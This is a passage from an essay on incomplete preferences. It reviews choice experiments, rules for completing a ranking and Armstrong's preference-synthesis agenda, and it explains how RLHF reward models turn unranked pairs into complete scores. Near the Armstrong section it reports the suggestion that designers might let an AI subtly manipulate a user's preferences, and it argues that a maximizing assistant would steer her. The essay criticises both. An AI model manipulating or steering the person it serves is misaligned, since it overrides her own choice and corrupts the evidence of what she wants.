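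However, someone who skips menus has fewer chances to contradict herself. Costa-Gomes and colleagues adjust for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have looked consistent on the same menus. The scores are then about 61% for people free to skip and 57% for people forced to choose, which shrinks the difference from 14 percentage points to 4. In a further experiment in Alicante, with pairs of money lotteries, the two groups showed no significant overall difference. On average, forcing people to choose seems to do modest harm to their consistency.

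The harm falls mainly on people who find decisions hard. Participants filled in a questionnaire about how easily they make decisions, and the least and most indecisive thirds compare as follows:

| Share with no contradictory choices | Decisive third | Indecisive third |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 70% | 47% |
| Could defer | 72% | 78% |

These figures don't correct for skipped menus, but the 31-point difference among indecisive people is probably too large for skipping alone to explain. Forced answers from people like Ana are the least trustworthy.

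It is less clear that the people who deferred had gaps in their preferences. In theory, the fee rules out indifference, since nobody should pay to postpone a choice between equally good headsets. But a participant in the second experiment paid 50p only if that menu came up and she also won, so deferring once cost her about half a penny on average. In return, she avoided thinking about a menu she would probably never see again. The first experiment also included menus with a single headset, where there was nothing to compare, and 58 people deferred on at least one of them. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left these people out of the main analysis, which kept 86 people in that group. The second experiment had no such menus, so the researchers couldn't identify people who deferred for reasons unrelated to comparing headsets.

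Missing information seems to matter less. Deferral was about equally common in the first experiment, where people could try out the headsets before their final choice, and the second, where they learned nothing new. For 81% of those who deferred, a model with incomplete preferences fitted their choices better than a model with a complete ranking, though it fitted perfectly for only 30%. The experiments didn't include a sweetening test, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that deferral alone can't identify a gap.

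### Saying "I don't know"

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) had a main sample of 639 people online compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for instance, paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Each person made 50 comparisons twice. On one pass they had to rank one gamble above the other. On the other they could also answer that they ranked the two exactly the same, or "I don't know how I rank" them.

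To reward honest answers on the optional pass, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers, ignoring any pair they marked "don't know", and then choose between two other gambles for them. Ana can similarly use "don't know" to tell her assistant which of her choices not to learn from. Participants also couldn't use "don't know" to satisfy a taste for randomizing, since it didn't trigger a coin toss.

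On the optional pass, 39% of people said "don't know" at least once, but they did so for only about 3% of all comparisons. Even among those who used the answer, the average was 3.3 times out of 50. Several findings suggest that they didn't mean indifference or want to save effort:

- When a gamble appeared against an exact copy of itself, 93% of people ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said "don't know".
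- People tended to say "don't know" about gambles with very different payoffs, and "the same" about more similar ones.
- "Don't know" took 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 8.8 for a strict preference. The difference is only marginally significant, but someone avoiding effort should have been quicker.

Uncertainty about the word of the day doesn't explain much either. Of the people who were sure how likely the word was to be a verb, 36% still reported a gap. When Nielsen and Rigotti repeated the experiment with stated odds, 37% did. The gaps therefore seem to come mostly from unsettled attitudes to risk, so they resemble Ana's range of weights more than the gaps in Cettolin and Riedl's experiment do.

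Nielsen and Rigotti also checked whether the answers fitted the theory. If someone can't rank gamble A against a reference gamble, she shouldn't prefer the reference to a gamble that pays more than A in every case. Of the relevant strict preferences, 87% fitted this prediction. The same prediction holds when she ranks A and the reference equally, where the figure was 89%, so the check can't distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference. A sweetening test would show whether a slightly better gamble also stays unranked.

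Someone with a hidden ranking would also say "I don't know how I rank them", so a defender of the epistemic view can accept all of these results. People certainly give this answer when they lack information. In a separate treatment with 200 people, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs. When two gambles differed only in a hidden amount, 36% said "don't know". About half did when awkward arithmetic also obscured the hidden amounts. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign that gaps are more common in complex choices, but it could equally be a sign that ignorance is more common in them.

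Forcing an answer again made people less consistent. Circular choices were far more common on the forced pass, and the pairs that people had marked as equal or unranked explain about a third of them. People also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated when they were free not to state any. Since 95% of participants reversed at least one, Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that nearly everyone has gaps in their preferences, including many they don't notice.

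That estimate attributes too much to gaps in people's preferences. Someone with a complete ranking who slips at random on 6% of questions has a 94% chance of at least one reversal over 45 comparisons. A better argument from Nielsen and Rigotti is that people tended to reverse their answers on the same pairs that others marked "don't know". But a difficult pair could lead one person to slip and another to answer "don't know" honestly, even if neither has a gap. Nielsen and Rigotti also conclude that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well when the options are simple.

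Researchers can also separate the two attitudes by letting people choose several options at once. In *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), 282 people could select more than one bundle of gift cards from a menu. It takes several menus to tell someone like Ana from someone like Ben, so the study compares how well choices across menus fit a complete ranking and rival models, including one in which people pick any undominated option.

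In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) try to detect gaps in people's preferences using only the number of people who chose each option. They give every option an upper and a lower utility, and apply the method to the 2018 mid-term elections in Ohio. Such a model is useful for large populations, but it can lose information about individuals. Ana's total for A runs from 4.4 to 5.6, and for the sweetened A from 4.6 to 5.9. Because the ranges overlap, a rule that compared only the ranges would leave the two unranked, although she prefers the sweetened post at every weight.

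### Choosing who lives

People have more reasons to decline a moral choice, so their refusal is easier to mistake for a gap in their preferences. In the Moral Machine, an online study published in 2018, millions of people chose which of two groups a self-driving car should spare when it couldn't spare both. In a 2020 reply, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued that the format had shaped the results. When they added the option of treating the lives equally, most people chose it for features such as sex and social status. Someone who had seemed to want a car that favoured executives over the homeless might want one that ignored social status.

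This is a serious objection to forced comparisons, but it isn't evidence of gaps in people's preferences. A person who wants the car to ignore social status has a definite preference for that policy over the other two, but the original question didn't offer it as an answer.

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, found a similar ambiguity when people decided who should get a kidney. Participants read about two patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants, and chose who should get the only available kidney. For 15 such pairs, 60 people had to choose a patient, while 62 others could also "flip a coin". The table combines the votes on all pairs, and the majority patient in each pair is the one who received more votes.

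| | Majority patient | Other patient | Majority patient's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Could toss a coin, ignoring 275 tosses | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Could toss a coin, splitting tosses evenly | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

If the group offered a coin toss and the group forced to choose were otherwise alike, the people who would have tossed a coin gave about 71% of their forced votes to the patient the majority favored. Their forced choices therefore weren't random, but reflected a leaning that the coin tosses had hidden. If people had tossed a coin only when they were indifferent, and chosen at random when forced, splitting the tosses evenly between the patients should have reproduced the forced result, but neither splitting the tosses nor ignoring them does so.

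One of the cases casts doubt on the idea, which a supporter of forced comparisons might draw from this, that asking for a choice uncovers hidden preferences. Two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most preferred to toss a coin when they could. The forced answers show which patient people choose when drinking is the only difference, but not that they think one drink a week should decide who gets a kidney.

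The coin tosses don't show a gap here either. Ana has to weigh work against family, but this case involves no such conflict because nothing favours the heavier drinker. People probably tossed a coin because they thought the difference was too small to matter, thought chance was fairer, or didn't want the responsibility. Since 30% of the votes in the second group were coin tosses, counting every toss as a gap would greatly overstate how common gaps are.

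In a larger study, 132 people each judged 40 pairs of patients with the option of tossing a coin, and 106 of them tossed at least once. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to each person's answers. For 27% of the 106, the best model was one in which people toss when the patients seem nearly equal. For another 21%, it was one in which people toss when both patients seem very deserving. A model in which people toss unless one patient is better in every respect was not the best for anyone.

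That last result counts against an extreme model of gaps, in which a person won't trade one consideration against another at any rate. Ana rejects only rates outside her range. McElfresh and colleagues also assume throughout that each person has a single utility function and sometimes declines to act on it. Their models can predict when people will toss a coin, but they can't show whether those people have a complete ranking.

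In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions repeatedly and gave them no way to decline. In two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, people judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs were repeated, with the patients and their details in a different order. Three of these were easy cases on which almost everyone agreed, and three were controversial.

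In the larger study, people gave their more frequent answer over 99% of the time on average for easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time for controversial ones. They changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult. A survey that asked each question only once would have recorded each answer as a firm preference.

Still, 86% is well above chance. Someone who answered at random would match her own more usual answer about 59% of the time over 20 repetitions. On one controversial pair, 63% of the answers favoured one patient and 37% the other, but individuals were fairly steady, so most of the disagreement was between people. Instability also doesn't show that someone has a gap, because a hidden weight close to the tipping point, combined with occasional slips, would produce it too. And a person with a real gap might give the same answer every time out of habit.

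### When the question supplies the ranking

Consistency is weak evidence of a hidden ranking if the questions themselves can make people consistent. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported an experiment in which students treated the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that price for each of several goods, such as a cordless keyboard or a bottle of wine, and then gave the most they would pay. Those whose digits were in the top fifth offered roughly three times as much as those in the bottom fifth. But almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cheaper trackball, and more for the better of two wines. The researchers used the term "coherent arbitrariness" for this pattern, in which an arbitrary number shifts prices together while largely preserving their order.

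Ana's weights have the same structure. No acceptable weight would make her prefer a post that is worse in both respects, so a stray influence can't change that ranking. But it could change how much family she would give up for a better laboratory. Suppose the assistant's first question happens to lead her to a weight of 0.42, and she sticks to it. All her later answers will agree with 0.42, so the assistant will seem to have found her hidden weight. If a different first question had led her to 0.5, her later answers would have agreed with that instead.

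The effect may be smaller than the original figures suggest. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported only weak effects of arbitrary numbers in similar experiments. But because an arbitrary number could still influence Ana's answer, an assistant trying to find out whether she has a hidden weight would need to know that she reaches the same one from different starting points.

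The headset experiments show a milder version of the problem. Among people who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, although they learned nothing new about the headsets. People who could defer showed no clear improvement. Excluding everyone's first five choices reduces the uncorrected difference between the groups from 14 points to 8. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that people were learning their preferences through introspection. They might also have been settling on a rule, such as always taking the better-known brand, because they had to answer somehow. Either process would make their choices more consistent, but only the first would uncover a ranking they already had.

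### How common gaps are, and whether they last

When declining to choose carries little penalty, a little over a third of people do so at least once (35% for headsets, 39% for gambles). The share of choices they decline varies much more, from 3% of comparisons between simple gambles to about one headset menu in six. Some of these refusals reflect ignorance or a wish to save effort, but people may also have gaps in their preferences that they don't report. The experiments with a built-in sweetening test make it unlikely that every refusal reflects indifference. Most plausibly, many people have some gaps but can rank most pairs in simple choices.

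Choices like Ana's could be quite different. Her posts differ greatly in ways that matter to her, and in Nielsen and Rigotti's data people were more likely to report gaps in their preferences when the options were far apart. But choices involving a few dollars or a headset are a poor guide to how people weigh a career against a parent.

There is even less evidence on whether gaps last. People who could put off choosing a headset did so about as often at the end of the session as at the beginning, so repetition alone didn't make them decide. Boerstler and colleagues followed people for two weeks, but their participants had to choose every time, and answering a question again isn't the same as reflecting on it. A better test would let people report a gap and check it by sweetening one of the options. It would then give them the missing facts and a few weeks to think, and vary the order in which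 they met the considerations. If people reached the same ranking in every order, they would probably have discovered it rather than created it. If they still couldn't rank the pair, the gap would have lasted through about as much reflection as people give most real decisions.

Until someone runs such a test, an assistant can't estimate well how likely Ana's gap is to close, but it can at least let her say that she has one. When people were offered this answer, they chose it in about one simple comparison in thirty, so by offering it the assistant would lose very little information about what she does prefer.

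## How different rules for completing a ranking treat the same person

Suppose Ana has told her assistant that she can't rank A and B, and more thought hasn't helped. But the assistant needs a full ranking, perhaps because its software requires one. Her preferences are consistent with many completions and give no basis for choosing among them, so the assistant needs a rule for picking one. Several rules have respectable defences, and which country Ana goes to depends on which rule the assistant uses.

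| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the middle weight, 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | A |
| Judge each post by its worst acceptable weight | 4.4 | 4.2 | A |
| Use a weight of 0.42, which she also accepts | 4.52 | 4.74 | B |
| Keep the present arrangement unless the alternative wins at every weight | 4.4 to 5.6 | 4.8 to 4.2 | B, if she already lives near her mother |

The middle of Ana's range depends on how she expresses it, so the middle weight is not a uniquely neutral choice. She could also express her range as the number of points of work that one point of family is worth to her. That number runs from 0.67 to 1.5, and its midpoint of 1.08 corresponds to a weight on work of 0.48, not 0.5. A scores higher than B at both weights. But if shorter hours raised B's family score to 6.7, A would still win by 5.0 to 4.85 at a weight of 0.5, while B would win by 4.92 to 4.88 at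 0.48.

### Keeping things as they are

In the 1980s, the economist Truman Bewley introduced the rule in the last row. Bewley (2002), *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, drops the assumption of completeness and adds one of inertia, under which a person accepts an alternative to her status quo only if she prefers it. Bewley was writing about uncertainty in Frank Knight's sense, where nobody can put a figure on the odds, but the rule works equally well with a range of weights. *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000) explains that inertia is meant to stop someone with incomplete preferences from making a series of inconsistent decisions. Under this rule, Ana can't end up back in a post she has left, because she strictly prefers each new post to the one before.

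The drawback is that Ana hardly ever moves. If she lives near her mother, A's work score has to rise from 8 to 9 before she will leave. If she is already abroad, B's family score has to rise from 6 to 9.5 before she will come home. Two people with her values, one at home and one abroad, would each turn down the other's job. Inertia produces a different ranking for each starting point, so if an assistant recorded "B above A" after seeing her stay at home, that ranking would reflect where she lived.

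It may also be unclear what counts as staying put. If Ana lives near her mother and her research contract is about to end, A would preserve her line of work and B would preserve her home. According to a review of Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the paper's central problem is to make the inertia assumption precise and defend its rationality, and Bewley gives three versions of the assumption.

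One advantage of the rule for an assistant is that it changes nothing in Ana's life without her clear approval. This is a good reason to wait as long as she loses nothing by waiting. But when both offers expire on Friday, declining A is as much a decision as accepting it.

### Completing with caution

Worst-case scoring has the most developed theory. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives a decision maker two rankings. The first contains only the preferences she could convince other people are right, and it usually has gaps. The second is complete and guides what she does, and it only has to be one that nobody could convince her is wrong.

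Their theory concerns doubt about probabilities, so Ben's case illustrates it better than Ana's. Suppose he doesn't know whether the post abroad comes with its own laboratory. If it does, its work score is 10 and the post is worth 5.56 to him. If it doesn't, the score is 5 and the post is worth 3.33. B is worth 4.67 for certain. The evidence puts the chance of a laboratory between 50% and 80%, so the post abroad has an expected value between 4.44 and 5.11, and the evidence isn't enough to rank it against B.

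Two conditions connect the rankings:

- *Consistency*: if the incomplete ranking puts one option at least as high as another, so does the complete one.
- *Caution*: if the incomplete ranking does not put an uncertain option at least as high as a certain one, the complete ranking puts the certain option at least as high as the uncertain one.

By Caution, B ranks at least as high as the post abroad. The same two conditions determine where the post abroad ranks among all the certain options. It beats a sure post worth 4.4 at every probability in the range, so by Consistency it ranks at least as high. It doesn't beat a sure post worth 4.5 at every probability, so by Caution it ranks no higher. Comparisons with sure posts between these two values show that it ranks equal to one worth 4.44, its expected value at the worst probability. Gilboa and his co-authors prove more generally that, given some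 standard conditions on each ranking, the complete ranking orders options by their lowest expected utility over the same set of probabilities that defines the incomplete one.

Completing the ranking changes neither Ben's tastes nor his evidence. Someone who shared both could use the middle probability, 65%, at which the post abroad is worth 4.78 and ranks higher. Caution adds an attitude Ben never expressed, that doubt should count against the uncertain option. Gilboa and colleagues call Caution a much more demanding assumption than Consistency and note that people have often criticized worst-case evaluation as unreasonable. Without Caution, the complete ranking can use a smaller set of probabilities, and if it also obeys independence, it uses just one. They add that the axioms a person accepts are a subjective matter and may depend on her culture or personality.

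An assistant could ask Ben how he feels about doubt, but his answer might be mixed. Girlanda (2014), in *From Preferences to Choice*, generalizes the model to someone who considers several completion criteria and whose attitude to them affects the final ranking. This seems more realistic, but the assistant then has to learn what Ben thinks about the criteria as well as the jobs.

The theorem doesn't cover Ana, because it assumes that the incomplete ranking has no gaps between outcomes that are certain. Her ranking has a gap between A and B, two posts she knows all about. Neither is uncertain, so Caution gives no reason to favour either, and the argument for judging options by their worst weights doesn't apply to them.

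### The scale behind a worst case

The formula also has a problem with Ana's weights that it doesn't have with Ben's probabilities. Ben has one utility function, so changing its scale affects all his expected utilities alike. Ana has a different function for each weight, so the result can depend on the units chosen for each, as it did when her functions were added together. So far, the dreadful post has scored 0 and a perfect post 10 at every weight. Suppose the assistant keeps the dreadful post at 0 but gives 1 to a version of B with a family score of 10. On the old scale, that version scores 7.2 at a weight of 0.4 and 5.8 at a weight of 0.6, so the assistant divides all the old scores at 0.4 by 7.2 and all those at 0.6 by 5.8.

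| | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.6 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

B now has the better worst case, although Ana's preferences are exactly what they were.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva avoid this problem for lotteries over money in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (2015). Their decision maker has a set of utility functions, each of which increases with money. For every function, she works out the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that is as good as the lottery, and she values the lottery at the lowest of these sums. In their example, someone offered an even chance of $0 or $10,000 thinks it is worth between $3,500 and $4,500, and so pays at most $3,500. Since a certainty equivalent is a sum of money, it stays the same when a utility function changes scale. They contrast this rule with a 2002 model by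 Fabio Maccheroni, which takes the lowest expected utility, as worst-weight scoring does for Ana.

They also show that if an incomplete ranking of lotteries satisfies the usual expected utility conditions and puts more money above less, it has exactly one cautious completion. This completion follows the motto "when in doubt, go with certainty". It could explain the pattern in Yudkowsky's example of the certain $1 million, where people stop favouring the safer option once neither option is certain. In a well-known experiment of this kind by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of subjects chose a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000. When both chances were divided by four, 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. But Cerreia-Vioglio and his co-authors point out that someone who completes a ranking cautiously is indistinguishable from someone whose preferences were complete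 and cautious all along. So an assistant that sees Ana play safe with money can't tell from this whether her preferences have gaps.

The same trick could remove the scale problem for Ana's posts if a series of posts that every weight ranks in the same order served as the yardstick in place of money. Versions of B with different family scores would work. On that yardstick, B is worth 6 at every weight, while A is worth 5.3 at a weight of 0.4 and 9.5 at 0.6, so the cautious figure for A is 5.3 and B wins. But versions of A with different work scores would also work. A is then worth 8 at every weight, while B is worth between 5.7 and 9, so the cautious figure for B is 5.7 and A wins. Whichever post is on the yardstick counts as the sure thing, and caution favours it, much as inertia favours wherever she already lives. *Caution and reference effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva,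 2024) links caution to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. Careers have no yardstick as obvious as money, so somebody has to choose one, and that choice determines which job Ana gets.

Worst-case scoring gives odd results when the assistant can also choose a lottery between the jobs. On the original scale, a lottery that gives Ana a one-in-three chance of A, and B otherwise, scores 4.67 at every weight. Its worst case beats A's 4.4, so the assistant would choose the lottery over A, making B the more likely result even though it ranks A higher. If the draw gave B and the assistant could still switch, it would switch to A. Gilboa and colleagues deliberately allow this preference for mixtures, because a mixture can protect someone against unknown odds. But Ana will have only one of the two jobs, so the lottery doesn't protect her from anything. Worst-case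 scoring also doesn't keep all her strict preferences. She prefers A to a post that scores 4.4 on both values, but the two have the same worst score.

### Cleaning up inconsistent choices

So far the assistant has known Ana's range of weights, but it might know only what she picks. Suppose it asks her to choose between A and B on ten separate days, and she picks A six times and B four times.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the complete ranking closest to a person's choices, using a measure they call the swaps index. For each choice, they count the available options that a ranking places above the one she took, which is how many options it would have to swap past to reach the top. They select the ranking with the smallest total. If she chose A six times and B four times, ranking A above B leaves four swaps and ranking B above A leaves six,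 so A comes first. When there are more than two options, the index treats picking the worst post as a bigger mistake than picking the second-best. An older method, which Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985, keeps the largest set of choices consistent with a single ranking, so it counts both mistakes equally.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the lower one when the higher one is available. Ana chose A six times and B four times when both were available, so their rule leaves the pair unranked. They say that no criterion can rank more pairs without overruling a choice. Putting A first would mean treating four of her ten answers as mistakes.

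The swaps index works well if Ana has a hidden ranking and sometimes makes mistakes. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that it recovers a person's true preference under many models of error. It works less well if she has no ranking. If she chose by tossing a coin each day, her ten answers would split evenly only about 25% of the time. Otherwise the index would rank one post first, and another ten days might reverse the result. The assistant can reduce this danger by storing the number of swaps with the ranking, since four swaps in ten choices is a very poor fit.

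A common worry about Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is that it may rank too few options to guide anyone. A single contrary choice unranks a pair. Suppose Ana firmly prefers one post to another but picks the other by mistake on 5% of questions. The chance that she has made at least one mistake is 40% after 10 questions and 92% after 50. An assistant using this criterion will therefore be able to rank fewer of her options as it observes more of her choices.

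Bernheim and Rangel concede that the criterion won't settle every comparison, but say that it can be refined in principled ways and that it converges to the standard approach as the anomalies in someone's behaviour become small. Bernheim adds, in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, that useful theories of behaviour generally assume a good deal of underlying coherence, so the criterion can settle many comparisons. This is a fair reply for a person whose choices conflict in a few predictable ways. It helps less with scattered mistakes, which can affect the choice between any pair of options.

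A refinement could help there by leaving out choices the person made in error. If Ana had misread the leave policy on the four days when she picked B, the assistant could set those answers aside and rank A first. But suppose she picked B on the four days when she had just spoken to her mother. Someone might see those answers as distorted by guilt, or as the only ones she gave with the facts vividly in mind. Ana would have to say which, and if she can't, leaving the pair unranked describes her better than ranking A first because she picked it six times out of ten.

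### Synthesizing one utility function

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks that behaviour can never reveal preferences by itself, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and irrationality. His 2019 research agenda therefore looks for preferences in people's mental models and tries to combine all of one person's preferences into a single utility function. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an interview about the agenda, presents it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what a person wants, while its designers supply the assumptions and the method. The steps are roughly these:

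1. *Collect partial preferences.* A partial preference compares situations that differ in one respect, with everything else held fixed. Ana would rather have a better laboratory, and she would rather see more of her mother. Each preference has a strength. If she has never considered a question, the AI works out what she would answer to a brief hypothetical one. It has to be brief because long questioning can create preferences she didn't have.
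2. *Sort them.* Some preferences are about the world, some are about what kind of person to be, and some, called meta-preferences, are about which preferences to have.
3. *Generalize them.* Machine learning groups similar preferences and extends each group until it ranks all possible worlds in that one respect.
4. *Add them up.* The AI puts the groups on a common scale and adds them according to their weights, so that conflicting wishes produce a compromise.
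5. *Apply the meta-preferences.* If Ana wants to be less ambitious, her ambitions count for less.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* describes aggregation as starting at the highest level of meta-preferences and working down, with the procedure changing after each level.

The hypothetical questions fill in cases that Ana has never thought about, and generalizing fills in cases that nobody has asked about. Step 4 closes her gap between A and B. Armstrong wants the person's own mental exchange rate to determine how her preferences combine, but Ana's exchange rate is a range, so the choice of scale has to settle the exact rate. If the AI divides each score by the full ten points and adds the results with equal weights, A wins by 1.0 to 0.9. If it instead measures each value from the worse of her two offers to the better one, each offer gets 1 for the value on which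 it is ahead and 0 for the other, so they tie.

How preferences are sorted also affects the result. Armstrong suggests that preferences about what kind of person to be are more fragile than others, and that the AI might combine them with a smooth minimum, a formula whose result stays close to the lowest score. If Ana sees being a scientist and being a good daughter as part of who she is, B now wins, because its lower score is 3 and A's is 2.

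Armstrong knows that his method involves many arbitrary choices, but he defends filling the gaps anyway. He argues that utility functions tend to be much more stable than other kinds of preferences when an agent can modify itself. He expects human preferences to become fixed before long, and would rather build something stable now than let unstable preferences drift until they settle. He also denies that there is a true utility function to discover, so he doesn't think an AI that constructs one is missing the real one. And he hopes that the arbitrary choices won't matter much, because every reasonable version should avoid disaster. For instance, a strong preference against killing everyone should lead any version to avoid that outcome.

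The argument is persuasive about disasters, but it doesn't help with A and B. Both are decent jobs, so every version of the synthesis could pass the test and still give different answers about where Ana should live. The earlier finding that an agent may have no reason to keep its gaps supports Armstrong's worry that they won't last, but gaps can close in better or worse ways. If Ana commits herself to her research next year, she closes this one herself. A utility function built from her preferences today would close it now, using whatever scale the designers happened to choose, and its stability would then make it hard for her to change. Armstrong accepts that his method captures a person at one moment and that moral growth is hard to fit into it.

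He also lists an unsolved problem, which is that people tend to reject values others impose on them. If an AI told Ana that she really preferred A, she would probably say no. He suggests involving her in constructing the ranking. He also says that designers might want the AI to subtly manipulate her preferences towards the synthesis if they were confident it was safe. Manipulation might well get her to accept the ranking, but her agreement would then be no evidence that the ranking had been hers.

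Armstrong could give a better answer, because his utility functions can depend on how an outcome comes about as well as on the outcome itself. A function could give a high value to Ana making the choice herself and a low value to the assistant making it for her. This would capture much of her objection while keeping the ranking complete. But the function would still need a number for "Ana chooses A" and another for "Ana chooses B". If the numbers differed, an assistant that maximized the function would have a reason to steer her towards the option with the higher number, unless the function also penalized steering. If the numbers were equal, a slightly better laboratory in one option would make them unequal and give the assistant the same reason to steer her.

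## AI systems trained on forced comparisons

Armstrong's method would fill the gaps in Ana's preferences deliberately. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a chatbot on people's judgments, also fills such gaps, whether or not anyone intends it. Annotators read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Engineers use these picks to fit a reward model, a program that scores any answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The scores put all possible answers in a complete ranking, even if the annotators couldn't rank some of the pairs.

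### One score for each answer

Reward models generally rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x) is the score of answer x, the probability that a person picks x over y is

exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))]

Only the difference between the scores matters. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked, a lead of 1 gives the higher one a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Engineers fit the model by adjusting the scores to make the picks people made as probable as possible. If the job offers were two answers and Ana picked A six times out of ten, the best fit would put A ahead by 0.41, because that lead gives A a 60% chance.

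Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a more general version, called Boltzmann rationality, for any number of options. It adds a number for how reliably the person picks the best option, from choosing at random to never making a mistake. In both versions, Ana's four picks of B can only be noise around a slight preference for A. The scores can't represent her as not having ranked the two, because A's score must be higher than, lower than or equal to B's.

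Some developers skip the reward model and use the same formula to train the chatbot directly on the picks, a method called direct preference optimization. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) place both methods in a tradition that usually assumes each person has a complete ranking of all outcomes that doesn't change with context. They also object that a pick doesn't record the person's reasons. Someone who puts her career first looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under pressure from other people.

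### Ties and gaps

Some models let people call two answers equal. In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson added a third outcome to Bradley and Terry's formula, a tie, which becomes less likely as the answers' scores move apart. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon, includes a simpler rule. A person picks x if its utility exceeds y's by more than a fixed threshold. If the utilities are closer than that, she can't tell which is higher.

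Unlike exact indifference, a tie of this kind can remain after a small improvement, so one sweetening test may not distinguish it from a gap, but a series of improvements can. Suppose four versions of A have work scores of 7, 7.5, 8 and 8.5, all with 2 for family. Ana prefers each to the one before, but she can't rank any of them against B, which has 3 for work and 6 for family. With a weight of 0.4 on work, even the best version scores below B, 4.6 to 4.8, and with a weight of 0.6, even the worst scores above it, 5.0 to 4.2. The threshold rule allows at most two of the versions to tie with B. Under that rule, Ana prefers each version to the last only if each step is larger than the threshold, so any three versions span more than two thresholds, and B can't be within one threshold of all three.

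Someone with a threshold reads a single scale imprecisely, whereas Ana has several scales that rank the options differently. Benavoli and colleagues make the same distinction, and count only conflict between scales as proper incomparability. An assistant that recorded the gap in Ana's preferences as a tie would give A and B nearly the same score, so a modest improvement to the laboratory would be enough to make it accept A.

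### What annotators can report

The best-documented training data are several years old. In 2022, OpenAI had annotators rank several answers at once and let them mark ties. In 2023, Meta's annotators for Llama 2 had to pick one of two answers and then say how much better it was. The weakest option was "negligibly better / unsure", and Meta's training formula counted the chosen answer as the winner even when annotators selected that option. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, could pick a winner, call the result a tie or say that both answers were bad.

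None of these formats has an option for reporting a gap. Either Ben or Ana could answer "tie", and someone who hasn't checked the facts could also answer "unsure". Benavoli and colleagues overlook the formats that allow ties, but they are right that annotators can't report incomparability.

Developers also train chatbots on written principles, as Anthropic does with its "constitution". Wang argues that this doesn't allow for hard choices either, because training still settles the trade-offs between principles in advance, in a reward model that outputs a single number.

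### A gap that looks like noise

Benavoli and colleagues work out what a reward model would make of someone like Ana. Suppose she has two utility functions, her work score and her family score, and never makes a mistake. If she has to pick between options she can't rank, she combines the two with whatever weight comes to mind, and each time she draws a fresh weight. The weights cluster around a mean *t*, and a strength *s* says how tightly. Their Lemma 4 states that for large *s*, the probability that she picks x over y is approximately

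Φ( L / (τ × D) ), where τ = √(t(1 − t)/s)

L is x's lead in total score at the mean weight, and D is the absolute difference between x's lead on work and its lead on family. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

Suppose Ana's mean weight is 0.5 and the strength is 100. Then τ is 0.05, and about 95% of the weights that come to mind are within her range of 0.4 to 0.6. A leads B by 5 on work and trails by 4 on family, so D is 9. A's total lead is 0.5, and 0.5 / (0.05 × 9) = 1.11, which gives a probability of 87%.

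| Ana's choice | L | D | Chance of picking the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.5 | 9 | 87% |
| Sweetened A or B | 0.75 | 9.5 | 94% |
| Sweetened A or A | 0.25 | 0.5 | almost 100% |

To someone who sees only her choices, Ana looks like a person with one utility function who prefers A but picks the other option by mistake 13% of the time. The lemma's formula has the same form as a standard model of noisy choice, except that the noise varies from pair to pair and is greatest when her values favor different options.

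In Bradley and Terry's formula, an 87% chance of being picked corresponds to a score lead of about 1.9, and a 94% chance to a lead of about 2.8. The sweetened A should therefore lead A by about 0.9, and Ana should pick it over A only about 70% of the time. She actually picks it every time, so no three scores fit her choices. An engineer with all three rates could tell that the formula was wrong for her.

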